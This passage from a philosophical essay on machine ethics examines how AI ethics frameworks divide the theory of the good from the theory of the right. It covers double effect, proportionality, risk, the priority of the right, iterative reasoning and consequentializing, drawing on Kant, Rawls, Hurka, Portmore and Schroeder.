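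The program also forbids too much, because it rules out any action in which a bad effect leads to *any* good one. Suppose the hospital performs autopsies on the 25 patients whom Beta kills. If helpfulness is the only value, the autopsies are neither good nor bad, and the program permits Beta. If the designer adds knowledge as a value, the autopsies become good. The deaths now lead to something good, so double effect forbids Beta. Yet the doctor's reasons haven't changed, and the deaths are no more a means to the cures than before. The verdict of a principle with a wide connection to the theory of the good has changed for a reason unrelated to the principle.

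The survey *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) includes a formulation by Lindner and colleagues that avoids this result by requiring that no negative consequence be a means to the *goal*. The medical program already contains the doctor's goals because Kant's formula uses them. A designer could make double effect forbid an action if one of its aims is bad or if a bad effect leads to one of its aims. Beta would pass despite the autopsies, the doctor with a rival would fail, and Gamma would still fail because the cures by transplant are among its aims. The change takes only a couple of lines, but it needs the aims as a further input, which neither a theory of the good nor a record of causes contains.

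Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue for this extra input with two self-driving cars that have the same utilities and the same options. Each has to hit either a person or a dog, and each hits the dog. But one car has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Double effect permits the ordinary car's action and forbids the other's. The two cars can have the same utilities if utilities measure how good or bad the effects are, which is what a theory of the good is for, but not if they measure what each car wants.

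They conclude that anyone checking a system for compliance needs access to at least its intentions and prohibitions. A completely opaque system can't be checked, and asking it what it intends means relying on its honesty. A classical planner is easier to check because its designer gives it an explicit goal. A BDI agent also stores intentions, but the 2016 process uses only its beliefs and desires.

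*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention using an agent's own causal model, its beliefs about what causes what. Instrumental goals count as intended, but side effects do not, even if the agent is almost certain they will happen. A robot surgeon whose operation kills the patient did not intend the death if it was operating to save the patient. Because this definition depends on beliefs, a record of actual causes can't replace it. If someone pushes a man in front of a trolley to stop it, and the trolley stops for an unrelated reason, the push was still an attempt to use him as a means. The 2017 framework's test would not classify him as a means, because his death in fact saved nobody.

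The programs also define a means differently. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test removes everything involved in the bad effect from the description of the situation and checks whether the good effect still follows. The test separates switching from pushing but goes wrong when the same person is involved in both effects. A vaccination might make someone's arm sore the next day and make them immune two weeks later. If we remove the person, nobody becomes immune, so the sore arm counts as a means to immunity and double effect forbids the vaccination. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge a similar problem and call the definition a first cut. The causal chains of Berreby and colleagues avoid it, provided nobody lists a sore arm as a precondition of immunity.

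Some philosophers distinguish more sharply between using harm as a means and intending it. Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe it, permits some acts in which harm is a means, as long as the agent doesn't explicitly intend the harm. A program that treats all harm used as a means as intended can't represent this view.

### What a total hides

For proportion, the 2017 framework checks that an action's total weight is not negative. A single total is convenient because it makes any two theories of the good interchangeable, but it can hide what a principle needs. Suppose that a hospital has three ways to spend a small budget, and that we can measure gains and losses in well-being on one scale:

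| Option | Effects | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Operate | one patient loses 60 through pain and gains 100 in health | 40 |
| Postpone | one patient loses 60 because her operation is late, and 100 others gain 1 each from shorter queues | 40 |
| Redecorate | 40 patients gain 1 each | 40 |

Act utilitarianism ranks the three options equally, and all of them pass the benefits-versus-costs test. But many people would object to making one patient suffer badly so that a hundred others can wait slightly less, and they could fairly deny that a shorter queue is a "grave" reason for her suffering.

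Reporting the good and the bad separately helps only a little. The totals become 100 good and 60 bad for both operating and postponing, and 40 good and 0 bad for redecorating. They still don't distinguish operating from postponing, which differ in who bears the loss. If we add up the effects for each person, the worst-off person affected scores 40 under operating, −60 under postponing and 1 under redecorating. Under a principle that protects the worst-off, operating ranks first and postponing last.

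In the 2017 framework, the record of a good or bad effect includes how many people it affects, but not which people, and the model of the Good combines the effects of each event into one number. The 2018 French version, whose short title is *Cadre déclaratif modulaire de raisonnement éthique*, keeps a separate weight for each event, each person or group affected, and each value, and combines these weights in the theory of the right instead. Its own principles still add up all the weights, but it suggests that a designer concerned with fairness could total them for each individual and then use the lowest total. This arrangement seems better, because people who agree about how much each person or group gains or loses can still disagree about whether one person's loss is worth other people's gains, which is a disagreement about the right.

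It doesn't suit every theory, however. Ross counted the distribution of happiness in proportion to merit as a good in itself, and this good belongs to a whole outcome, not to any one event or person. A designer who followed Ross would need a theory of the good that assigns value to whole outcomes as well as events.

The theory of the right may need more than a full list of each person's gains and losses. Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, consider an agent that must decide whether to make a vaccine compulsory. The main conflict is between personal liberty and collective safety. The reasoning changes if many people are allergic to the vaccine, and changes radically if most of those people have the same gender or ethnicity. The number of people harmed and the harm to each could be the same whether or not they share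 a gender or ethnicity, so applying a principle against discrimination would also require information about which groups they belong to.

Each extra item adds to what a new theory of the good has to supply. A bare ranking of outcomes from best to worst is a respectable theory of the good, but it couldn't replace the one in the French version. The *ACE modular framework for computational ethics* offers a sensible compromise by specifying what extra information about the domain each principle needs. A designer can then check in advance which principles a given theory of the good can support.

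*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* observes that rewarding learning agents for outcomes suits a consequentialist principle. The doctrine of double effect also requires separating an outcome's good effects from its bad ones. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord point out that many planning models can't do this because they assign a single reward to each state of the world as a whole. They suggest describing states by several variables and giving each variable its own utility.

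Information alone does not determine what counts as a proportionate reason, so somebody has to choose a threshold. Berreby and colleagues require only that the total is not negative, while Govindarajulu and Bringsjord require a net benefit above a positive threshold, which they set at 0.5 in their trolley cases, with each death counting as −1. *Embedded ethics: some technical and ethical challenges* tests formal versions of utilitarianism, deontology and double effect on a dilemma about a drone, and concludes that formalising them does not remove subjective choices but makes them easier to locate. The threshold is a clear example of such a choice, and it belongs to the theory of the right because two people could agree on every utility and still set it differently.

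### Probability and the attitude to risk

None of the programs for double effect described here handles uncertain effects. Cointe and colleagues say in the French version that they have not tried uncertain consequences and would like to add reasoning about causes. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also leave probability for later work.

The French version of the medical case nearly raises the problem. The disease has six variants, and the doctor can't tell which patient has which but knows how common each variant is. The program converts these percentages into exact numbers of patients out of 100, which is impossible with only one patient. Beta then has a 30% chance of a cure and a 25% chance of death, and it is unclear whether a ban on killing forbids it. If the ban covers any action that *might* kill someone, it rules out driving to work, and if it covers only actions that will certainly kill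 someone, it permits Russian roulette. The code of conduct therefore needs its own threshold for how probable a death must be before the ban applies.

The probabilities belong with the account of causes, because how likely a drug is to kill someone is not an ethical question. The French version suggests that a designer could replace its causal model with a Bayesian one, which works with probabilities, as long as the results fit the same format. But that format lists which events cause which and has no place for their probabilities, so the principles would have to change too.

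To apply the doctrine of double effect, the program needs the probabilities of whole chains of events, not just of each effect. Suppose that an action has a 50% chance of killing someone and a 50% chance of saving someone else. If the rescue is equally likely whether or not the death occurs, the death doesn't seem to be a means to it. But if the rescue happens whenever the death does and never otherwise, the death may well be a means to it.

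An agent also needs an attitude to risk. Suppose one drug is certain to cure 15 patients, while another has an equal chance of curing 60 or killing 20. If a death cancels out a cure, the risky drug has an expected total of 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 20 = 20, so an agent that maximises the expected total would choose it. An agent that makes the worst possible outcome as good as possible would choose the safe drug. Both agents use the same values and probabilities, so here the attitude to risk is part of the theory of the right.

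A designer could try to put caution into the theory of the good instead, by counting each death as four cures. The risky drug would then score 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 80 = −10, and an agent that maximises the expected total would choose the safe drug. But deaths would also count for more in every other choice, including those that involve no risk. The score of a treatment that is certain to cure 50 people and kill 30 would fall from 20 to −70.

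Adjusting the value of whole outcomes would avoid this. If negative totals, rather than deaths, counted fourfold, the risky drug would still score −10, but the certain treatment would keep its score of 20. The 2017 framework and its French version attach their weights to effects rather than whole outcomes, so in designs like these it is easier to keep the attitude to risk in the principles.

For uncertain cases, Berreby and colleagues recommend the principle of the least bad consequence to an agent that assumes each action will turn out as badly as it can. However, their program simulates only one outcome for each action and picks out the worst event within it, which may be less bad than what could happen if the action turned out differently. To apply the principle to the safe drug and the risky drug, the program would have to simulate each drug several times, once for every way things might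 go, and compare the results.

Uncertainty also makes it harder to judge other agents. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* bases blame on what the agent believed before acting. It cites a 2008 study by Cushman, who found that people's judgements of how wrong an action is depend largely on the agent's mental state, while their judgements about punishment also depend on what the action caused. Suppose one doctor gives the risky drug after reading that it is harmless, another gives it knowing the odds, and 20 patients die in each case. An agent with only a record of the deaths and their causes would have to judge the doctors alike.

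## Whether the good can be defined before the right

In the 2016 model by Cointe and colleagues, the goodness process runs first and the rightness process uses its results. This order suits a classical utilitarian, who can say how good pleasure is without knowing anything about right and wrong. But some philosophers think that what is good depends partly on what is right. The argument that an agent built in this order cannot follow them runs like this:

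1. The goodness process uses the agent's beliefs, desires, actions, value supports and moral rules, and nothing else.
2. The rightness process runs afterwards, so the agent has no verdict on what is right while the goodness process is running.
3. On some moral theories, whether something is good depends partly on what is right.
4. To apply such a theory, the goodness process would need a verdict that doesn't exist yet.
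5. Therefore, an agent that runs the two processes once, in this order, cannot apply such a theory.

Steps 1 and 2 follow from the model's definitions. Step 3 is a claim about moral philosophy that fits some theories better than others. Step 4 is less secure than it looks, because the good might depend on the right even if the program never has to look up a verdict.

### Pleasure in someone else's pain

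Many people think that a torturer's enjoyment has no value, or makes the situation worse, because of what he is enjoying. If they are right, pleasure is a conditional good, meaning that its value depends on something else.

Hurka distinguishes two ways of assigning value in such cases. Suppose that a pleasure would be worth 5 if it were innocent, but that a torturer's having it makes things 3 worse. On the first method, the pleasure's own value changes from 5 to −3. On the second, it is still worth 5 as a pleasure, but the combination of the pleasure and its object has a further value of −8. The total is −3 either way. A programmer would probably prefer the second method, since every pleasure keeps a fixed value and the combination is entered separately.

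Moral rules in the 2016 model label actions, not pleasures, so consider a household robot that can please its owner by showing him a film. The designer could write a rule that pleasing people is moral unless what pleases them is someone's pain. "My owner enjoys watching people suffer" is an ordinary belief, so the goodness process can apply this rule without further information. The exception refers to pain, which is bad, but not to wrongdoing. Hurka's account of virtue and vice has the same structure throughout. Pain is evil, so enjoying it is evil, so being ashamed of enjoying it is good. Each judgement depends only on the ones before it, and none depends on what is right. The torturer is therefore a good objection to hedonism, but doesn't show that the good can't be defined before the right.

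An example from Kant is harder to explain without using the right. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, he imagines a man who delights in annoying peaceable people and finally gets a sound beating, and claims that everyone would approve. Perhaps a bystander's satisfaction at this beating is better than the torturer's pleasure because the man deserved it. Hurka could still explain the difference without using the right, since on a prominent view people deserve to suffer if they are vicious, and vice is a matter of their attitudes to good and evil. (Even then, he doesn't think a bystander should simply enjoy the sight. The bystander should be glad of the justice but also somewhat sorry that the man is hurt.) But someone might object that a beating by a mob is unjust however vicious the victim is, and that satisfaction at an injustice has no value. A program built on this view would need a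 verdict on the beating to check whether the rule about satisfaction applied. That verdict is about an action, so it would have to come from the rightness process.

### Satisfactions that require injustice

Rawls made this kind of claim about whole societies. Suppose that 100 people each gain 1 unit of satisfaction from treating a minority as inferior, and that the minority's ten members each lose 5 units. A utilitarian who counts only satisfaction gets a total of 100 − 50 = 50, and can reject the discrimination only if it has other bad effects that outweigh this gain. In Rawls's theory, *justice as fairness*, satisfactions that require violating justice have no value in the first place, so the 100 units don't count and the total is −50. Principles of justice thus limit what can count as good, a feature of the theory that Rawls called the *priority of the right*.

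To apply it, a program would have to know which satisfactions require an injustice before adding them up. In the 2016 model, the goodness process would need this information to decide whether an action that satisfies people is moral, but any principles of justice would be in the rightness process.

Rawls avoids circularity by giving two accounts of the good, one defined before the right and one after it. The *thin theory* comes first and covers things that people need whatever else they want, such as liberty, opportunity, income and self-respect. Rawls imagines people choosing principles of justice without knowing their place in society or their particular aims, and the thin theory explains what they would try to secure. The *full theory* then uses those principles to define further goods, such as being a morally good person.

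A theory of justice can give priority to the right and still use ideas of the good. Rawls (1988), in *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, calls it a misunderstanding to think otherwise and lists five such ideas that his theory uses: goodness as rationality, primary goods (those in the thin theory), permissible conceptions of the good, the political virtues, and the good of a well-ordered society. The word "permissible" is a sign that at least one of these ideas depends on the right.

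A designer could reproduce this sequence, but not with the 2016 model as it stands. The agent would need one goodness process before its principles of justice and another after them. If the agent were also meant to promote the goods in the full theory, it would need a further step to decide how.

### Generosity and honesty

Words like "generous" and "honest" describe an action and also seem to recommend it. In the 2016 model, value supports describe an action and moral rules recommend it. This separation works only if a designer can describe generosity without using any idea of what people ought to do.

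Suppose Robin Hood steals Peter's purse and gives it to Paul. The demonstration program would count this gift as generous, but many people would object that nobody can be generous with someone else's money. The designer could require the giver to own the money, and legal ownership is an ordinary belief. But Robin might deny that Prince John has any right to the taxes he collects, whatever the law says. If generosity depends on who is *entitled* to the money, its value support depends on the right.

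Honesty has a similar problem if it rules out lying by omission, as Cointe and colleagues suggest it could. Suppose a doctor's neighbour is mistaken about another patient's illness. The doctor keeps quiet because of her duty of confidentiality, and most people wouldn't call that dishonest. Silence seems to be a lie by omission only when one owes the other person the truth. If so, the program would need to determine what the doctor owes her neighbour even earlier than in the previous examples, because it must match her silence to a value before applying any moral rule.

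A defender of the model could reply that the doctor's silence is slightly dishonest but justified. This reply keeps obligations out of the description and leaves the justification to the rightness process. It also means calling a lot of blameless behaviour dishonest, which matters if the agent has to explain itself to people who use the word in its ordinary sense.

### Kant's paradox of method

Kant claimed more generally that the moral law comes first, and that the concepts of good and evil come "only after it and by means of it". He called this a paradox because the good looks like the natural foundation for a moral law.

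Timmermann explains in *The Law and the Good. Kant's Paradox of Method* that Kant was answering a reviewer, Hermann Andreas Pistorius, who had objected in 1786 that a will can't be good just because it follows some law. Pistorius argued that the law must itself be good, and that what makes it good must be the end it serves. This is still a strong argument for defining the good before the right.

Kant replied by working out what would follow if Pistorius were right. The mere thought of an object doesn't make anyone pursue it, so something has to connect the object to the will. If no law does this, only the prospect of pleasure can. But people have to learn from experience what pleases them, and different things please different people, so a good defined this way could never support a law for everyone. Actions would be good only as means to something pleasant, and nothing would be good in itself.

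Timmermann doesn't think that all of this would have persuaded Pistorius. Kant appeals to the distinction people make between the good and the pleasant, but an opponent needn't define the good as the agent's own pleasure. Pistorius also doubted that anything could be good without being good *for* something, so he might have welcomed the conclusion. Timmermann finds an argument about justification stronger. If two people want the same scarce water, one for coffee and the other for tea, each can show that water is a good means to the drink, but neither person's taste gives the other a reason to give up the water. A chain of means that ends in what someone likes therefore can't provide a justification that everyone can share.

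Kant's argument relies on the doubtful claim that only pleasure could connect an object to the will. A perfectionist would say that people have reason to pursue knowledge whether or not they enjoy it. The claim is even less convincing for a program, which will pursue knowledge if a designer writes a principle telling it to. The argument is therefore a weak objection to building agents that start with the good.

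His conclusion matters more to a designer who wants a Kantian agent. Cointe and colleagues list Kant's categorical imperative among the ethical principles, which the agent would apply after the goodness process had finished. But Kant holds that an action is good in itself because it conforms to the moral law, so the goodness process would need the result of applying the imperative before it could label any action moral. The designer could leave the value supports and moral rules empty, let the rightness process test each possible action, and label whatever passed as good. Such an agent could run, but its theory of the good would only repeat the verdicts of the rightness process.

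### Being good as being correctly desired

Other philosophers explain the good in deontic terms without relying on Kant's view of the will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* describes two accounts of this kind. *Fitting-attitude* accounts start from the idea that to be good is to be desirable, where "desirable" means "correctly desired" rather than "able to be desired". Henry Sidgwick's formula is that the good is what ought to be desired. On T. M. Scanlon's *buck-passing* account, to call something valuable is to say that its other properties give people reasons to respond to it in certain ways.

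Robin's program can illustrate the buck-passing account. A designer could delete generosity from the program and write a single rule that giving to someone else is moral if that person is poor. The program would still label the same gifts as moral. A buck-passer would say that Paul's poverty was already the reason to give, and that calling the gift generous adds no further reason.

Under Sidgwick's formula, the goodness process would need a standard for what people ought to desire before it could classify anything as good. Running the rightness process first wouldn't supply that standard, because that process evaluates actions rather than desires. The model would need another part to evaluate desires. Scanlon's account is easier to accommodate, since a designer can treat the conditions in value supports and moral rules as reasons.

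### The case for putting the good first

The best-known objection to these accounts is the *wrong kind of reason* problem. Suppose that a demon will kill your family unless you desire that a stranger suffer. Plausibly, you ought to have this desire if you can. By Sidgwick's formula the stranger's suffering would then be good, but the threat hasn't made it any better. Scanlon's account faces the same problem, because the threat is a reason to respond to the suffering as if it were good.

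One reply is to count only the reasons that come from the thing desired, not those that come from the advantages of having the desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a doubt about whether this distinction is general enough. If the demon instead threatened to kill your family unless you cheated at a game, you would have a strong reason to cheat, but cheating still wouldn't be a correct move, and this example doesn't involve desires. A defender could say that the right kind of reason is one that bears on whether the thing is good, but then the definition of "good" would contain the word "good".

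A similar practical problem would arise in a program. If an agent worked out what is good from what it ought to desire, and judged desires partly by their consequences, anyone could change its values by threatening it. If an agent starts with the good instead, a threat can change what it should do but not what is good or bad, so a stranger's suffering remains bad.

The case of the hiker hurt by a rockfall is another reason to start with the good. Her pain is bad, but there is no right or wrong action from which to derive its badness. This is a problem for views that derive all value from right action, but not for fitting-attitude accounts, which can explain the badness of her pain by the fact that people ought to want it to stop.

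Defining the good first makes a theory simpler. Rawls rejected utilitarianism but thought it owed much of its clarity to this order. He held that a theory that counts a fair distribution as one of the goods no longer defines the good independently of the right, because fairness belongs to the right. But *The Structure of Normative Ethics* (Kagan, 1992) lists equality and desert among the things that might make an outcome better. A designer who added equality to an agent's theory of the good would therefore still be defining the good first on Kagan's classification, but would be including part of the theory of the right on Rawls's.

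### Writing the condition into a moral rule

The simplest repair is to add a condition to the situation in a moral rule. The situation can't refer to the output of the rightness process, but a designer can often replace "if this is unjust" with a description of the unjust cases. For instance, the robot's rule about satisfaction at a beating could apply only when no court ordered the beating.

This works until someone changes the theory of the right. Suppose a designer believes theft is always wrong and writes the moral rule "sharing stolen food is immoral". A second designer then installs principles that allow a starving orphan to steal an apple. The program now permits the theft but still labels sharing the apple with his starving sister immoral. The old principle remains as a condition in the theory of the good, where the second designer may not think to look for it. This undermines an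 expected advantage of having two parts, which was that one could be replaced without changing the other.

Alternatively, the agent could store its earlier verdicts as beliefs. It could judge the beating, record that it was unjust, and use this belief to judge the bystander's satisfaction. Cointe and colleagues already store other agents' past actions as beliefs in the Robin Hood program, so recording verdicts on those actions would be a small extension. This approach keeps the theory of the good up to date as long as the agent judges the actions again after any change of principles. But the agent has to reach each verdict after the ones it depends on, which is impossible if two verdicts depend on each other.

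### Running the two parts repeatedly

When no suitable order exists, the agent could guess which actions are right, run the goodness process with that guess, run the rightness process, and repeat with the new verdicts until they stop changing. Whether this works depends on the moral theory.

Take a principle from Cointe (2016), in *Multiagent Based Ethical Asset Management*: an action is right if it is possible, desired and not immoral. Suppose that an agent has found a purse. It can return the purse and throw a party to celebrate returning it, and it desires to do both. Its only moral rule is that celebrating an action is immoral unless that action is right. The agent starts by assuming that nothing is right:

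| Round | Immoral | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the party | returning the purse |
| 2 | nothing | returning the purse, the party |
| 3 | nothing | returning the purse, the party |

The results settle in the second round. The party is immoral in the first round only because the agent hasn't yet judged the return of the purse. If the agent started by assuming that both actions were right, it would reach the same result.

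Now suppose that a gift is generous only if the giver doesn't have to make it, which is a fairly common view of generosity. Robin can give to Paul. His moral rule is that the gift is moral if it is generous, and his principle is that he must do whatever is possible and moral. He starts by assuming that he doesn't have to do anything:

| Round | Is the gift moral? | Must Robin give? |
|---|---|---|
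| 1 | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | no |
| 3 | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | no |

The results never settle because Robin's ethical views conflict, not because the program is faulty. If Robin must do everything generous, no gift can go beyond his duty. A human philosopher with these views would have to give one of them up. One solution is to allow what Kagan calls *options*, which are permissions to pursue one's own projects even when one could do more good otherwise. If Robin's principle requires only gifts that cost him little, an expensive gift is never a duty, so it remains generous in every round and the results settle at once.

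In a third case, the results settle but depend on the starting guess. Suppose that Ann wants to hold a party to celebrate Ben's party, and Ben wants to hold his to celebrate Ann's, with the same principle and the same rule about celebrations as before. Nothing in the moral theory favours calling the parties right or immoral. Both remain immoral if the agent starts by assuming that neither is right, and both remain right if it starts by assuming that they are.

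In Answer Set Programming, a designer wouldn't need to repeat anything. The solver applies all the rules at once instead of running the processes in sequence, so a rule about what is moral can refer to what is right. Written this way, the purse example has one solution, the example of Robin's gift has none, and the example of the two parties has two. The strict order therefore comes from the model's definitions, not from the language Cointe and colleagues used for their demonstration. A designer who relaxed the order could use the solver to check whether a moral theory gives a definite answer in a particular case.

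### The order of explanation and the order of computation

The remaining reply is that the good can depend on the right in a moral theory without depending on it in the program. Kagan's distinction between normative factors and foundations helps to show when this is so. *Normative factors* are the features that make an act right or wrong. Suppose someone has to steal a boat to save a drowning woman. The good result of the rescue counts in favour of taking the boat, and the violation of the owner's rights counts against it. If the woman is the rescuer's wife, he may also have a special obligation to save her. *Foundations* are theories that explain why these factors matter and others don't. A contractarian, for example, thinks the correct factors are the ones that suitably described bargainers would agree on.

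A theory can put the good first in its foundations but not in its factors. Rule consequentialists think the correct rules are those that would lead to the best results, so their foundation is the good. But the rules may forbid lying even when a lie would do more good, which makes the theory deontological at the level of factors. Conversely, contractarians don't start from the good, but their bargainers might agree to maximise it, which would make the theory consequentialist at the level of factors.

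Agents like Robin need the factors to reach a verdict, but their designers can use the foundations beforehand, when they decide what to put in. A Kantian designer could work out from the moral law that lying is wrong and then store "lying is evil" as a moral rule. The agent could apply the rule without consulting the law that explains it. The same goes for fitting-attitude accounts. Hurka points out that philosophers who consider goodness unanalysable usually agree with fitting-attitude theorists that people have reason to desire what is good, and disagree only about which fact explains the other. Designers on opposite sides of that dispute could give their agents the same value supports and moral rules. Step 4 of the argument is therefore false for these theories.

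The reply works less well when the factors themselves depend on one another. Whether a bystander's satisfaction at a beating has value may depend on whether that particular beating was just, and whether a gift is generous may depend on what the particular giver owes. A designer can't work out every such verdict in advance, so the agent would still need stored verdicts, an extra stage like the one in Rawls's theory, or repeated runs.

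It also assumes that a designer has finished the foundational work before the agent starts. An agent that revises its own moral rules would have to do some of that work itself. For example, a contractarian agent that met a new kind of case would have to work out what people would agree to before it could label any of its options moral.

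## Whether the same conduct can come from different divisions

One agent might obey a rule against killing, while another has no such rule but counts its own killings as extremely bad outcomes. If the second agent assigns suitable values to outcomes, the two will do exactly the same things. Replacing the rule with these values is an example of what philosophers call *consequentializing*, which means restating a moral theory as "bring about the best outcome" by adjusting what counts as best. If this is always possible, nobody can tell from an agent's conduct whether a prohibition belongs to its theory of the good or its theory of the right.

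### Moving a prohibition into the ranking of outcomes

Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, restates a moral theory in consequentialist form by taking whatever is relevant to whether an act is right in the original theory and making it relevant to how outcomes rank. For example, the view that breaking promises is wrong becomes the view that a broken promise makes an outcome worse. This method needs a broad notion of an outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, philosophers now usually count everything that would be the case if the agent performed the act, including the act itself, as part of the outcome.

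An agent might count each killing it commits as −100 and each killing by anyone else as −1, and always choose the outcome with the highest total. If it can prevent two killings only by killing someone, the totals are −100 for killing and −2 for refraining, so it refrains. If it can prevent a thousand that way, the totals are −100 and −1,000, so it kills. At exactly 100, the totals are equal and it may do either. A deontologist who thinks that enough lives at stake can override the ban on killing, and who sets the threshold at 100, would agree with all of these verdicts.

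*Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017) restates an absolute ban on lying as, roughly, the view that each agent should assign infinite disvalue to its own lies. Taken literally, this makes one lie as bad as fifty, so an agent that can't avoid lying altogether has no reason to lie less. The philosopher James Dreier, in a 1993 passage quoted in Brown's *Consequentialize This* (2011), suggests giving the forbidden act a "lexically prior" weight instead. The agent would then compare outcomes by its own lies first, and consider everything else only to break ties.

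The ethical judgment process of Cointe and colleagues can be restated in a similar way. Robin Hood's six principles can be assigned 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 points, in his order of preference, and each action's score is the sum of the points for the principles it satisfies. Each principle is worth more than all the less preferred ones together, so the action that wins the lexicographic comparison always has the highest score. Giving to Paul scores 16 + 4 + 2 = 22, stealing from Prince John scores 8 + 2 + 1 = 11, and waiting scores 2. A program that stored only these scores and chose the highest would select the same action as the original process. Its theory of the right would be only an instruction to maximise, and everything that distinguishes Robin from other agents would be in the scores.

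Conversely, utilitarianism can be restated in Kantian terms. The encyclopedia describes how to "Kantianize" it by keeping Kant's requirement to respect humanity and adding the assumption that an act respects humanity if and only if it produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The resulting theory looks Kantian but gives only utilitarian verdicts.

### A separate ranking for each agent and each moment

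The −100 agent treats its own killings as worse than other people's. Schroeder (2007), in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and ‘Good’*, shows why it has to. Suppose that Franz can stop Hans and Jens from each committing a murder, but only by committing one himself. If all murders are equally bad, he should do it. If everyone shares a ranking on which Franz's murders are especially bad, he should refrain, but then Hans ought to commit a murder if that would stop Franz. The ban is supposed to apply to all three men equally, so each of them needs a ranking on which his own murders are the worst:

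| Outcome | Franz's total | Hans's total |
|---|---|---|
| Franz murders one person | −100 | −1 |
| Hans and Jens murder one person each | −2 | −101 |

Franz ranks the outcome with two murders higher, and Hans ranks the outcome with one murder higher. Value is called agent-relative when the same outcomes rank differently for different agents.

A shared ranking can do more than this example suggests. Cullity (2015), in *Neutral and Relative Value*, points out that it could treat torturing someone *in order to prevent two tortures* as more than twice as bad as an ordinary torture, so that nobody should torture one person to save two. But suppose that Clara has decided to torture one person to save two others from torture, and David can stop her. People who accept the constraint usually think that Clara shouldn't do it, but also that David shouldn't stop her, since two people would then be tortured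 instead of one. The outcome without Clara's torture then has to rank higher for Clara and lower for David, which a shared ranking doesn't allow.

Making value relative to agents still isn't enough. The −100 agent would kill someone today to prevent itself from killing two people next week, because −100 is better than −200. Many people think this is wrong too. As the encyclopedia entry *Value Theory* (also by Schroeder) explains, value then has to be relative to times as well. Suppose a killing the agent commits now counts as −100 and any other killing, including its own past and future ones, counts as −1. Today it refrains, because −2 is better than −100. Next week, when it is about to kill the two people, the same outcomes score −200 and −1, so the outcome it rejected ranks higher.

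The ranking has reversed even though the agent hasn't learned anything or changed its mind. A designer can write an ordinary theory of the good once and install it in many agents, but this theory needs a different ranking for each agent at each moment.

### How much can be restated

Dreier argues that every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart that gives the same verdicts in every possible world, and Portmore defends much the same claim. Schroeder uses the name "Dreier's Conjecture" for the bolder claim that agent-relative consequentialism is so compelling that charity requires us to suppose everyone already believes it.

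In 1991 Graham Oddie and Peter Milne proved that, under what Schroeder's entry calls "pretty minimal assumptions", there is always some agent-neutral ranking, shared by all agents, that gives the right verdicts when everyone maximises it. A remark of Brown's suggests how such a ranking could exist even in the case of Franz and Hans, which seems to rule it out. Two agents can conflict over a ranking only if they both face a choice between the same outcomes. If an outcome is an entire possible world, Franz and Hans may never have the same worlds to choose between.

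Clara's case shows how this might work. It contains three possible worlds:

- Clara decides against torture, and the two others are tortured.
- Clara tortures her victim, and the two others are spared.
- Clara tries, David stops her, and the two others are tortured.

If this is also the order from best to worst, Clara should refrain and David shouldn't stop her. Counting each torture as −1 and Clara's attempt as −5 gives the same order, with totals of −2, −6 and −7. But this works only if an attempt at torture is worse than a torture. It also fails if Clara's act would stop the two other torturers from trying, because refraining would then score −12 and torturing −6. A shared ranking could presumably be adjusted further to avoid this, but it would look less and less like an account of what makes the world better. Schroeder's entry makes the same point about the general result, whose proof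 doesn't show that the ranking is plausible in its own right. Shyam Nair has argued that it can't be.

Brown looks for theories that can't be restated at all. He defines consequentialism generously, considering only a theory's verdicts and ignoring its explanations. But he requires a single ranking of all possible worlds such that, in every choice, the right options are exactly the top-ranked ones. He proves that a theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

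- **Agent neutrality:** which options are right doesn't depend on who is choosing.
- **No moral dilemmas:** every choice includes at least one right option.
- **Dominance:** if *x* is right and *y* is wrong in one choice, *y* is never right in any choice that includes *x*.

Constraints like Franz's violate agent neutrality. Brown assumes here that any agent could face any set of worlds, and he acknowledges that dropping this assumption might help the consequentializer. Absolute prohibitions violate the condition on dilemmas if an agent can't avoid breaking one of them, as in Berreby and colleagues' medical program, where the code of conduct leaves the doctor no permissible option.

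Dominance rules out *satisficing* theories, which require only that an outcome be good enough. Suppose an option is right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as every alternative. If three options produce 100, 80 and 120, the option worth 100 is right and the option worth 80 is wrong. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the option worth 80 becomes right, although the option worth 100 is still available. Brown finds the same problem in a theory that lets agents leave their own well-being out of the total, and in one that forbids an option only when some alternative is better for someone and worse for nobody.

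Under Brown's definition, making value relative to agents doesn't make a theory consequentialist. A single ranking that covered everyone's standpoint would have to compare outcomes as Franz sees them with outcomes as Hans sees them. No verdict depends on that comparison, so many rankings fit the verdicts equally well and none of them is *the* good. This requirement is strict, and Dreier and Portmore both count agent-relative theories as consequentialist, so the dispute is partly about how to use the word "consequentialist".

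The other two limits are harder to avoid. Dreier replies that theories with moral dilemmas aren't plausible anyway. Martin Peterson suggested ranking the options in a circle, so that each is worse than another and all are wrong, but many philosophers deny that "better than" can be circular.

### Whether agent-relative value is a kind of value

Consequentialism appeals to people partly because they already understand the word "better", and it seems odd to forbid someone to do what would be best. Schroeder objects that "good relative to Franz" isn't an ordinary phrase and may not inherit this appeal. The phrase can't mean "good for Franz", since keeping a promise may be bad for him and the theory still has to rank it high relative to him. If the phrase is just a label for whatever would make the theory give the right verdicts, any other label would do as well. Schroeder imagines "Agent-Relative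 Orangeology", the theory that everyone ought to maximize what is orange relative to them. It would give the same verdicts, but nobody would find it compelling.

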